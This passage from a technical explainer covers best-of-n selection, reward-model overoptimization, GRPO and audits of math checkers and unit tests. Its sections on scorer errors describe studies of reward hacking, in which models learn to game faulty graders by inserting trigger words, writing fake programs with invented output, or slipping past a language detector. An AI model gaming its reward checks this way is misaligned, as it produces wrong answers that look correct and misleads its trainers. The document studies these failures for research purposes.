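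More sampling can therefore do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. If a correct program scores 1 and a wrong one scores −4, returning a program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. The scorer in the table falls just short of that even at p = 0.3. Stroebl and colleagues applied this penalty to HumanEval results from four models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each model. With a large enough penalty, it was zero. The harm grew much faster for some models than for others, and they could not explain why.

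### Graded scores and overoptimization

With an accept/reject scorer, the success rate in the formula levels off as n grows but never falls. With a graded scorer, the success rate can fall, as it did when Cobbe and colleagues sampled more than 400 solutions per problem. As n grows, the selected answer tends to have a higher score, and the scorer may be least reliable among the highest scores.

Suppose a judge ranks a model's answers to a question, and 20% of the answers in the bottom half are correct, as are 70% of those in the next 49%. Only 10% of the answers in the top 1% are correct, because most are wrong answers with a feature that the judge overrates. A random answer is correct 44% of the time. Best-of-6 raises this to 66%, but best-of-64 lowers it to 42% and best-of-256 to 15%.

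Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this as an integral. Let u be an answer's position in the score ranking, from 0 to 1, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at that position. The expected quality of the returned answer is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

The factor n·u^(n−1) is the density of the winner's position. At n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% about half the time. Selection depends only on the scores' ranks, so rescaling the scores has no effect. V can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning some higher-scoring answers are worse than lower-scoring ones.

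The same density shows how far selection moves the output away from the model's usual behavior. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. For best-of-n it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

and it equals this when no two answers tie. The divergence is 1.8 at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000, so each further increase takes far more samples. An accept/reject scorer moves the output less because all accepted answers tie. For the problem with p = 0.3 above, the divergence can't exceed 1.1 however many samples the program draws.

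Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to chart the rise and fall. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer. Then they selected answers with a proxy and scored them with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

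gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly overoptimization reduces it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. They chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of a later experiment at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, but they found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. Developers also can't use the formula to locate the peak for a new scorer without first fitting α and β to gold scores.

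Some kinds of error never cause a decline. Gui and colleagues worked out what happens when the score equals the true quality, within a limited range, plus random error:

| Scorer's errors | True quality as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Keeps improving toward the best possible |
| Laplace distribution (large errors more common) | Levels off below the best possible |
| Heavy-tailed distribution (very large errors not so rare) | Falls back to that of a random answer |
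| Normal, but with the largest spread on bad answers | Can fall below that of a random answer |

When a scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from a large error than from a good answer. A more accurate scorer delays the resulting decline in answer quality but does not prevent it.

They also looked for declines in practice, using public data with 32 answers per question and known correctness. They tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, and in only six of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, was the top-scoring eighth of answers worse than average. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two samples and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. With three others, any selection reduced accuracy, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at 32 samples. One of these was Nemotron-340B, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem. These results suggest that overoptimization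 is uncommon at this scale but lowers accuracy substantially where it occurs. They don't rule out declines beyond 32 samples.

### Choosing more cautiously

The simplest remedy is to limit n. Gui and colleagues used half of the labelled data to identify the risky combinations and set a limit for each, then tested the limits on the other half. In the six bad combinations, the limits improved accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. Soft best-of-n, which picks at random but favors high-ranked answers, did almost as well. Across all 65 combinations, the limits improved accuracy by an average of only 0.85 points. Checking the top of the ranking predicted where a limit would help, but so did the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy, which many developers already measure.

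Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyzed why n is hard to set. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they showed that best-of-n falls short of an ideal policy by at most

C/n + ε√n

C measures how rarely the model produces what the ideal policy would. If the ideal policy returns only correct answers, C is 1/p. ε is the scorer's typical error on the model's own answers. With more samples, C/n shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good answer, but ε√n grows because they also include more answers that the scorer misjudges. The sum is smallest when n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so cutting the scorer's error to one-eighth makes that n about four times as large. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and a developer rarely knows C or ε for a new question.

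Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, computes a threshold from the sampled scores and gives each answer a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. It then picks an answer at random according to these weights, so an answer with a slightly higher score is only slightly more likely to be picked. A separate parameter controls how cautious the selection is, so drawing more samples does not make the choice more extreme. Huang and colleagues proved that the method achieves the best possible guarantee in their setting and that this guarantee does not get worse as n grows.

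Tests of the cautious method used Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and up to 8,192 answers per GSM8K problem. With OASST, the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest, ARMO-RM, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. Many of the differences on other benchmarks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the cautious method, because its level of caution was tuned while best-of-n always used the maximum n.

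Cautious selection can also reject good answers, so *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the degree of caution for each prompt. If high scores are rare, the method selects aggressively, with weights that grow exponentially with the score. If many answers score near the maximum, it moves toward the linear weights of InferenceTimePessimism. It distinguishes the two cases by applying the Hill estimator, a standard statistic for the tail of a distribution, to roughly the top √n scores. In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and open-ended instructions with up to 1,024 samples, best-of-n typically improved and then declined, and InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than InferenceTimePessimism and did not decline.

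Best-of-Tails needs no labelled answers, which makes it easy to use on new questions. But Hsu and colleagues warn that its estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and with 16 it uses just four scores. Scores alone may also fail to reveal the danger, since a cluster of high scores may contain good answers or bad ones. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores poorly predicted where limiting n would help, but they measured the spread differently and did not test Best-of-Tails.

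If a developer can label some answers, it makes sense to measure the scorer before deciding how to use it. Iyengar's SPLIT method estimates how hard the problems are and how often the scorer errs, typically from 8 to 64 labelled samples per problem in a pilot set. It then uses the success formula to choose the model, the number of samples and the number of scorer calls within a budget. On seven benchmarks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

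Even with a good scorer, there is reason to stop sampling early, because each extra sample takes compute and adds less than the last. The best of n samples ranks at n/(n + 1) on average, so four samples reach the 80th percentile and 16 reach the 94th. Doubling from 16 to 32 adds only three more percentile points. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) proposes drawing one batch and then deciding whether a second is worth the extra compute and delay. Four more samples raise the best answer by 31 points on average if it is at the 50th percentile, but by less than 2 if it is already at the 90th. In simulations, this rule matched the scores of ordinary best-of-n with less compute. It still selects answers by score, so it doesn't correct the scorer's errors.

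### Training a model to select

Another approach is to build a better selector. GenSelect gives a language model the question and all the candidate answers at once and asks for the number of the best one. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to do this. They took about 37,000 mathematics problems that the model solved less than half of the time. For each problem, they showed it 2 to 16 of its own solutions, of which at least one but no more than half were correct. The model was rewarded for choosing a solution that an automatic checker had already labelled correct. Like Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, the trained selector needs no reference answers.

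The table shows each method's accuracy when choosing among eight solutions generated by the original Qwen3-1.7B. HMMT is a mathematics competition like AIME, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 45.4% | 37.9% | 25.0% | 33.5% |
| Majority vote | 63.3% | 52.6% | 25.0% | – |
| Untrained 1.7B selector | 48.8% | 38.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
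| Selector trained on mathematics | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Untrained 8B selector | 65.8% | 55.4% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| Perfect selector (pass@8) | 70.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 45.6% |

On AIME 2024, the trained selector closed about 80% of the gap between a single answer and a perfect selector. On HMMT, it closed 40% of the gap, a gain of 11 points, while majority voting did not help. Its lead over voting on the two AIME sets was less than two points, which is too small to mean much with 30 problems in each set. The selector also worked on solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. With eight solutions per AIME 2024 problem, it raised accuracy from 76.3% to 85.8%, where a perfect selector would reach 90%.

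The gains on code were smaller. A second selector, trained on programs labeled by unit tests, reached 36.8% on LiveCodeBench, barely more than the one trained on mathematics. Toshniwal and colleagues think this is partly because code is harder to compare and partly because unit tests give less reliable labels. A buggy program that passes the tests counts as correct in the training data, so training rewards the selector for choosing it.

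## How does reinforcement learning learn from a scorer, and which errors does it tolerate?

Best-of-n has to sample and score again for every new question. Training uses the scores to change the model so that a single answer is more likely to be good.

### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

The simplest method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A developer samples several answers to each training problem, discards those the scorer rejects, and trains the model to reproduce the rest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, treats this method and reinforcement learning as versions of one procedure.

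If the model learned to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, each round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by t/f, where t and f are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the scorer accepts. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a model that solves a problem 30% of the time would solve it 79% of the time after one round and 97% after two. Best-of-n with this scorer can never pass 79%, but training can because its second round starts from a better model. Real fine-tuning is less exact, and developers care more about new problems than about those in the training set.

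The calculation also assumes that the scorer accepts every wrong answer with the same probability. Suppose instead that 1% of the model's replies are lists of numbers, which the scorer always accepts, while it accepts 90% of the correct replies. Correct replies start out 30 times as common as lists, but each round multiplies that ratio by 0.9, so lists become more common in round 33. Few developers would run 33 rounds of fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning repeats the cycle of sampling, scoring and updating hundreds of times, in smaller steps.

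Rejection sampling also trains the model only on accepted answers, and easy problems dominate that training data. If the model samples eight answers per problem, a problem it solves 90% of the time supplies about seven correct answers, while one it solves 2% of the time usually supplies none. GRPO trains the model on incorrect answers as well.

### GRPO step by step

For each training problem, GRPO samples a group of G replies from the current policy and scores them. It then converts each score r into an advantage, which measures how much better the reply did than the rest of its group:

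A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Finally, it raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

Suppose the model writes eight replies to Beth's problem and the scorer accepts two. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted reply gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each rejected reply gets −0.58. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the rarer outcome gets an advantage that is larger in magnitude. If the scorer had accepted seven of the eight, each accepted reply would get +0.38 and the single rejected reply would get −2.65.

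GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage, so when a reply corrects an earlier mistake, the mistake gets credit too. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second model, the critic, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, so it doesn't need a critic.

Two further terms keep the updates small. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the full formula, in which GRPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the reply's new probability to its old one. Clipping removes any gain from moving this ratio further outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The second term penalizes the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Many developers set this penalty to zero.

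### When grading fails during training

Suppose both accepted replies to Beth's problem are correct, but the scorer crashes on one and the framework records a 0. The mean score falls to 0.125. The other correct reply now gets +2.65, and the one that crashed the scorer gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong replies, so training pushes the model away from a correct answer.

Masking the failed reply, which means leaving it out of the update, avoids this. The mean and standard deviation also have to exclude the reply, or the other seven will still get distorted advantages. With the reply fully removed, the remaining correct reply would get an advantage of +2.45, and the six wrong ones would each get −0.41.

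The damage is greater on easy problems. If all eight replies are correct and the scorer crashes on one, recording a 0 gives that reply −2.65, one of the strongest signals in the batch. If the crashed reply is masked instead, the other seven scores are equal, so the problem has no effect on the model. Random crashes mostly add noise, but if long replies crash the scorer more often, recording a 0 also trains the model to write shorter replies.

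With masking, a wrong reply that crashes the scorer does not get the negative advantage that other wrong replies get, so crashes can become more common as training suppresses those other replies. A developer who masks failures should track how often they occur.

Replies that reach the length limit before giving an answer are harder to classify because the model is partly responsible for them. According to Gupta and Joshi, penalizing these replies adds noise to the reward, and masking them helps only when the limit is short.

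### Groups with identical scores

If all eight replies get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The chance of this is less than 1% for a problem that the model solves in half its attempts, 43% for one it solves in 90% of them, and 85% for one it solves in 2%.

The open-source training system described in *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and samples more problems until the batch is full, which let it reach the same performance in less time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this filter removes most of the hard problems and concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. It proposes drawing more samples on hard problems instead. For a problem the model solves 2% of the time, drawing 64 replies rather than eight raises the chance of at least one success from 15% to 73%.

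Neither method distinguishes a correct answer from a false positive. If the model cannot solve a problem and the scorer accepts one wrong reply out of eight, that reply gets an advantage of +2.65 and the filter keeps the group. Training can therefore reinforce an exploitable scorer error most strongly on problems that are too hard for the model.

Partial credit can also create differences in reward within a group. If eight programs all fail a test suite but pass between zero and six of its ten tests, a reward equal to the share of tests passed lets GRPO favor those that pass more. This helps when passing more tests means being closer to a solution, but it can mislead training when a useless program, such as the one that always returns 6, passes some of the tests.

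Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. If seven programs score 0.50 and an eighth scores 0.51, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct reply in a group of eight would get. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips this division, so it would give that program an advantage of only about 0.009.

### Why random errors scale the signal by J

Let f again be the false-positive rate, and let m be the false-negative rate. The formula that linked measured accuracy to true accuracy in the first section also gives the expected score of a single reply. With c = 1 for a correct reply and c = 0 for a wrong one,

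expected score = f + (1 − f − m) × c = f + J × c

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant f. What remains is the difference between correct and wrong replies, multiplied by the Youden index J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so in a large group the expected advantage of a correct reply exceeds that of a wrong one by

J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q = f + Jp

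Here p is the share of replies that are correct and q is the share that the scorer accepts. When p = 0.25, a perfect scorer gives a gap of 2.31, the distance between +1.73 and −0.58 in the example above. If f and m are both 0.1, J is 0.8 and the gap falls to 1.75. Training still pushes the model in the right direction, but about three-quarters as strongly.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this result to predict the course of training. In their simplest case, with one type of correct reply and one type of wrong reply, p changes at the rate

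dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p rises toward 1. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move, and if J is negative, it falls toward 0. A positive but small J only slows the process: at J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps. Progress is slow when p is close to 0 or 1, and a model that never produces a correct answer cannot start learning.

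They tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, with about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts, trained for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty, and measured accuracy on other problems using the original tests. The model's accuracy before training was 12.8%.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
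| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. The theory also predicts that the noisy runs with positive J will eventually catch up with the clean one, but the experiment ended too early to test this.

At J = 0.3, false positives harm training more than false negatives do, which may be because they leave a smaller gap. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the formula gives a gap of 1.55 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, because false positives add more variation to the scores. In groups of eight, the gaps are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60, because with only false negatives most groups contain no accepted reply.

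Under the large-group formula, random false negatives do more harm than random false positives on problems that the model solves 87% of the time. The analysis of late training by Rad and colleagues supports this, because the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives but only 1/t with them. So random false positives may do more harm only when the model still fails most of the time.

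A KL penalty limits the damage from a misleading scorer but doesn't make training improve the model. The penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model, and training settles where this pull balances the reward. If J is negative, that point is below the reference model's accuracy. If J is positive, it is above the reference model's accuracy but below 100%. In that case, a noisier scorer lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing learning, and longer training doesn't recover the lost accuracy.

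### How much random error can training absorb?

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a random share of the problems, they inverted the rewards of all four replies. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 75.9% with correct rewards, and to 72.0% with rewards inverted on 40% of the problems. At 50%, training failed. This fits the theory, since J is 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%. But tolerance also depends on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

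Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on code. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on MBPP, where the reward was the share of three unit tests passed, and evaluated it with error-free rewards. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average reward late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0 out of 100. It was 2 points below the clean run at 30% and dropped sharply at 40% and above. These figures are rough because there were only 90 evaluation problems, and the 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse than the clean run to 1.8 points better.

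Inverting every score in a group is fairly mild noise. It turns each advantage A into −A, so if it happens with probability e, the average advantage is (1 − 2e)A. When e is 20%, the average advantage is 60% of its original size. If all eight replies are correct, inversion gives them all the same score, 0, so there is no update.

Flipping the score of each reply separately gives the same J but does more harm. If all eight replies are correct and each score flips with 10% probability, there is a 57% chance that the group ends up with a mixture of scores. GRPO then favors some correct replies over others for no reason. Plesner and colleagues compared four kinds of noise, all at a rate of 10%:

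| What flips | Final reward, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4 |
| All results in a group | 88.3 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 88.1 |
| All results for one reply | 86.3 |
| A single test result for one reply | 85.2 |

Lv and colleagues argued that separate flips would have little effect on final performance, so they inverted whole questions instead. The code results suggest otherwise, although the last three rows come from only two runs each. So J does not fully determine the outcome, even for random errors.

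### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The theory assumes that an error is equally likely on every wrong reply. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the chance of an error depends on something the model can control. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers they could check exactly. They added one type of error at a time to an otherwise perfect scorer and trained two models with a variant of GRPO. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the sums and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

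| Error in the scorer | Qwen3-1.7B after training | OLMo3-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
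| Accepts any reply containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little harm here because the models learned to avoid the format that caused them, but systematic false positives did far more damage than accepting half of all wrong answers at random. The general pattern held across three repetitions and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

When the trigger word was "Certainly", the models added it at the start of a reply and mostly kept their arithmetic. Soon nearly every reply scored 1, which left nothing to learn from, and accuracy stalled. When the trigger word was "python", the models wrote what looked like a program, followed by an invented output. Such a reply always scored 1, while ordinary arithmetic scored 1 only when it was right, which was about one time in five at the start.

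J does not predict this collapse. The "python" scorer accepts every correct answer, so its J is 1 − f, which cannot be negative. The theory therefore predicts learning, or no change if f reaches 1. But J only compares correct replies with wrong ones, and does not measure whether the scorer also favors a style of reply in which the model usually gets the answer wrong. A model that adopts this style on hard sums can carry it over to sums it could have solved.

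Two other experiments support the same conclusion. When Egashira and colleagues changed the scorer to accept approximate answers on only one side of the right value, it made fewer errors at first but training went worse, probably because the change pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate. In the other experiment, the scorer rejected every correct answer written in English. J was close to zero at the start, yet both models learned to solve the sums. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

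### How often the model already produces the trigger

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) explains that a model can learn to exploit a scorer's error from repeated feedback, without seeing the scorer's code, because training reinforces whatever the scorer accepts. But the model has to produce the output that triggers the error. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote the trigger, "python", during training, and the faulty scorer worked as well as a perfect one.

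They then trained 51 copies of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. For each phrase they measured how often the untrained model used it and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that replies containing the phrase would get from a perfect scorer. A negative value means that these replies tend to be worse than others to the same problem. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

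| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that appeared with correct arithmetic spread during training, even when they were less common at first, and accuracy stalled. Phrases that appeared with wrong answers caused a collapse only if they were common. With the common phrase "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about half as common, and the model learned to solve the sums without it.

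All of these phrases appeared in at least 5% of replies before training, so the experiment provides little evidence about much rarer triggers. A full run of 500 steps generates 128,000 replies. A trigger that occurs once in a million replies would probably never appear, but one that occurs once in a thousand would appear more than a hundred times even if training did not reinforce it.

The scorer also has to reward an error consistently for models to exploit it. When the scorer accepted "python" replies half the time, the models did not exploit the error, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect scorer. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower, and Qwen's accuracy fell before starting to recover after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses only true correctness and does not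 depend on how often the scorer makes the error.

A simpler explanation is that the two styles compete. If fake programs earn a reward half the time, ordinary arithmetic becomes the better choice once the model gets more than half of its sums right. If fake programs earn a reward 80% of the time, the model has to get more than 80% right, and if they always earn one, ordinary arithmetic can at best match them.

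### Wrong reference answers

Some systematic errors don't give the model a trick that works across problems. Suppose the answer key for Beth's problem wrongly says 8. The scorer then rejects every correct reply and accepts every 8, so J is negative on this problem even if it is high over the whole dataset. The error also repeats each time the problem comes up, so it doesn't average out as random flips do. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, criticize Lv and colleagues' use of random flips because most scorers in use are fixed rules that repeat their mistakes.

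Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose reference answers were all wrong. The references came from the model's own mistakes, so the model could often earn the reward by repeating them. Accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on correct references. When only 10% of the references were wrong, the drop was 1.5 points. An earlier study had reported a smaller drop with the same references, but Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong ones were correct, and removed them.

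These results are compatible with the high tolerance for random flips because they concern a different kind of error. They are also much less severe than the collapse with "python", since repeating an old mistake earns a reward only on the problem whose answer key contains it. The effect of false positives in ordinary unit tests can be similarly limited. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found that these false positives raised the training reward by 8.4 points but made almost no difference to accuracy on other problems.

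### Gains that do not come from correct scores

Some of the apparent tolerance for errors may have little to do with the scorer. Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", without checking the answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 still peaked at 70.2%, before the replies grew so long that they hit the length limit. They conclude that training mainly brings out reasoning the model had already learned.

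Learning the answer format explains part of such gains. Zhu and Kang found that rewarding any reply with a boxed answer worked about as well as training on entirely wrong references. Plesner and colleagues penalized the model for leaving out the code block at every noise level, so it could learn the format even when the test results carried no information.

Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. J is zero for random rewards, so in theory they should produce no gain. Researchers disagree about the cause, and proposed explanations include a side effect of clipping and the presence of test problems in the model's pretraining data. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards.

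A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a noisy scorer is good enough. A more informative test is to train the same model again, rewarding only the format of its answers, and compare the results.

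## How reliable are answer checkers and unit tests as rewards?

Most of the experiments in the previous section deliberately added errors to a scorer. Several researchers have instead audited the scorers that developers use, measuring how often these reject correct answers and accept wrong ones.

### How an answer checker compares answers

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a reply, normalizes it, and compares it with the reference answer. Normalization removes differences that have no mathematical meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs and the choice between `\frac` and `\dfrac`, which print the same fraction at different sizes.

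The simplest method compares the model's answer and the reference answer as strings. A numerical comparison converts both answers to decimals and allows a small difference. A symbolic comparison parses both into algebraic expressions and tests whether their difference simplifies to zero, so it can accept (a + 5)(b + 2) as equal to ab + 2a + 5b + 10. Some checkers try all three methods in turn and accept the answer as soon as one succeeds.

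Even a checker that compares answers accurately can misgrade a response if it extracts the wrong answer from it. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

### How many correct answers do checkers reject?

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three open-source checkers on replies to problems from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labelled each reply as right or wrong by comparing it with the reference, and its labels closely matched two people's labels on a sample of 1,000. Huang, Zeng and colleagues later added a set of general science questions. The table shows recall, the share of correct replies that each checker accepted, for replies from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open reasoning model.

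| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The verl checker mostly matches strings, while the other two can parse LaTeX. The rules rejected one reply that gave an angle as 45° where the reference was π/4, and another that gave n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference used the equivalent notation for "n choose 4".

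The checkers rarely accepted wrong answers. On mathematics, their precision, the share of accepted replies that were correct, was at least 98.8%. Precision can make a checker look slightly better than it is when the model is usually right. For example, if 80% of replies are correct and the checker accepts 88% of those, a precision of 98.8% means it accepts about 4% of the wrong replies.

Recall was lower for stronger models, meaning the checker rejected a larger share of their correct answers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models can solve, because the answers are more complicated and can be written in more equivalent ways. A checker therefore understates a better model's lead. In training, it may also reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

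To estimate how much wrongly rejected answers harm training, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, once with Math-Verify alone and once with a small language model rechecking the answers that Math-Verify rejected. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0% with Math-Verify alone and 57.3% with the second check, and longer training did not close the gap. On the science questions, where Math-Verify rejects about half of the correct answers, adding a similar check raised accuracy on GPQA from 41.4% to 45.0%. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the exact differences are uncertain. But Gupta and Joshi describe another study with a similar result, in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected replies were correct and repairing such errors raised accuracy after training from 51.8% to 54.5%.

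The losses are modest because the model still gets a reward for most of its correct answers. They also fit the theory that false negatives weaken the training signal without changing its direction.

### The same answer, different verdicts

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checkers on rewritten reference answers rather than model replies. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, about 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a period at the end. A checker that rejects a rewrite must be wrong, so nobody has to label the results.

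| Checker | Accepted, among rewrites it claims to handle | Accepted, among all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 87% |
| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX mode | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression mode | 53.8% | 42% |

The headline range of 53.8% to 95.2% comes from the first column, where each checker is tested only on the kinds of answer it is designed for. The second column also includes Xin's counts for the other kinds. The string normalizer scores highest in the first column but not in the second, because it rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction.

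The last two rows show two modes of the same library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a paper that names only the library doesn't give others enough information to reproduce its scores.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the rejections in LaTeX mode. For example, this mode accepts `\frac{1}{2}` but rejects it if a period or a line break follows. Such errors should be easy to fix. A model in training can also learn to leave out the period, much as the models in the previous section learned to avoid a format that the scorer rejected.

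The cascade accepted every rewrite it could judge, but it crashed on the other 12.7%, including all the sets and unreduced fractions. If a training framework records these crashes as 0, every reply to a problem whose answer is a set gets the same score, so GRPO gets no training signal from that problem. Changing the answer's format doesn't help if the checker can't parse any form of it.

Xin also tried rewrites that do change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number. The cascade rejected all of these when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more, because its numerical comparison allows a relative difference of 0.01%, which is exactly 1 at 10,000. The other checkers rejected these answers at every size. This false positive is systematic, but a policy would have trouble exploiting it by guessing because the accepted range is so narrow. In the experiment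 by Egashira and colleagues, the scorer accepted anything within 10%, a range a thousand times wider. The cascade's tolerance is more likely to hide off-by-one mistakes in counting problems.

The acceptance rates in this audit don't estimate how often a checker would reject a real model's answers, because models don't produce the rewrites in equal proportions. For the mathematics sets, Huang and colleagues' figures of 78% to 95% are a better guide. Xin's method is more useful for finding which answers a checker mishandles, and a developer can run it on an ordinary processor before training.

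### Wrong programs that pass the tests

In 2023, the EvalPlus project created HumanEval+ by generating about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval had. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extra tests lowered models' pass@k by up to 28.9%. About 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions were also wrong.

Larger programming tasks have similar problems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a bug report or feature request and asks for a patch, a set of changes to the code. The model passes if its patch makes certain failing tests pass and doesn't break others. The original developers' patch is the reference.

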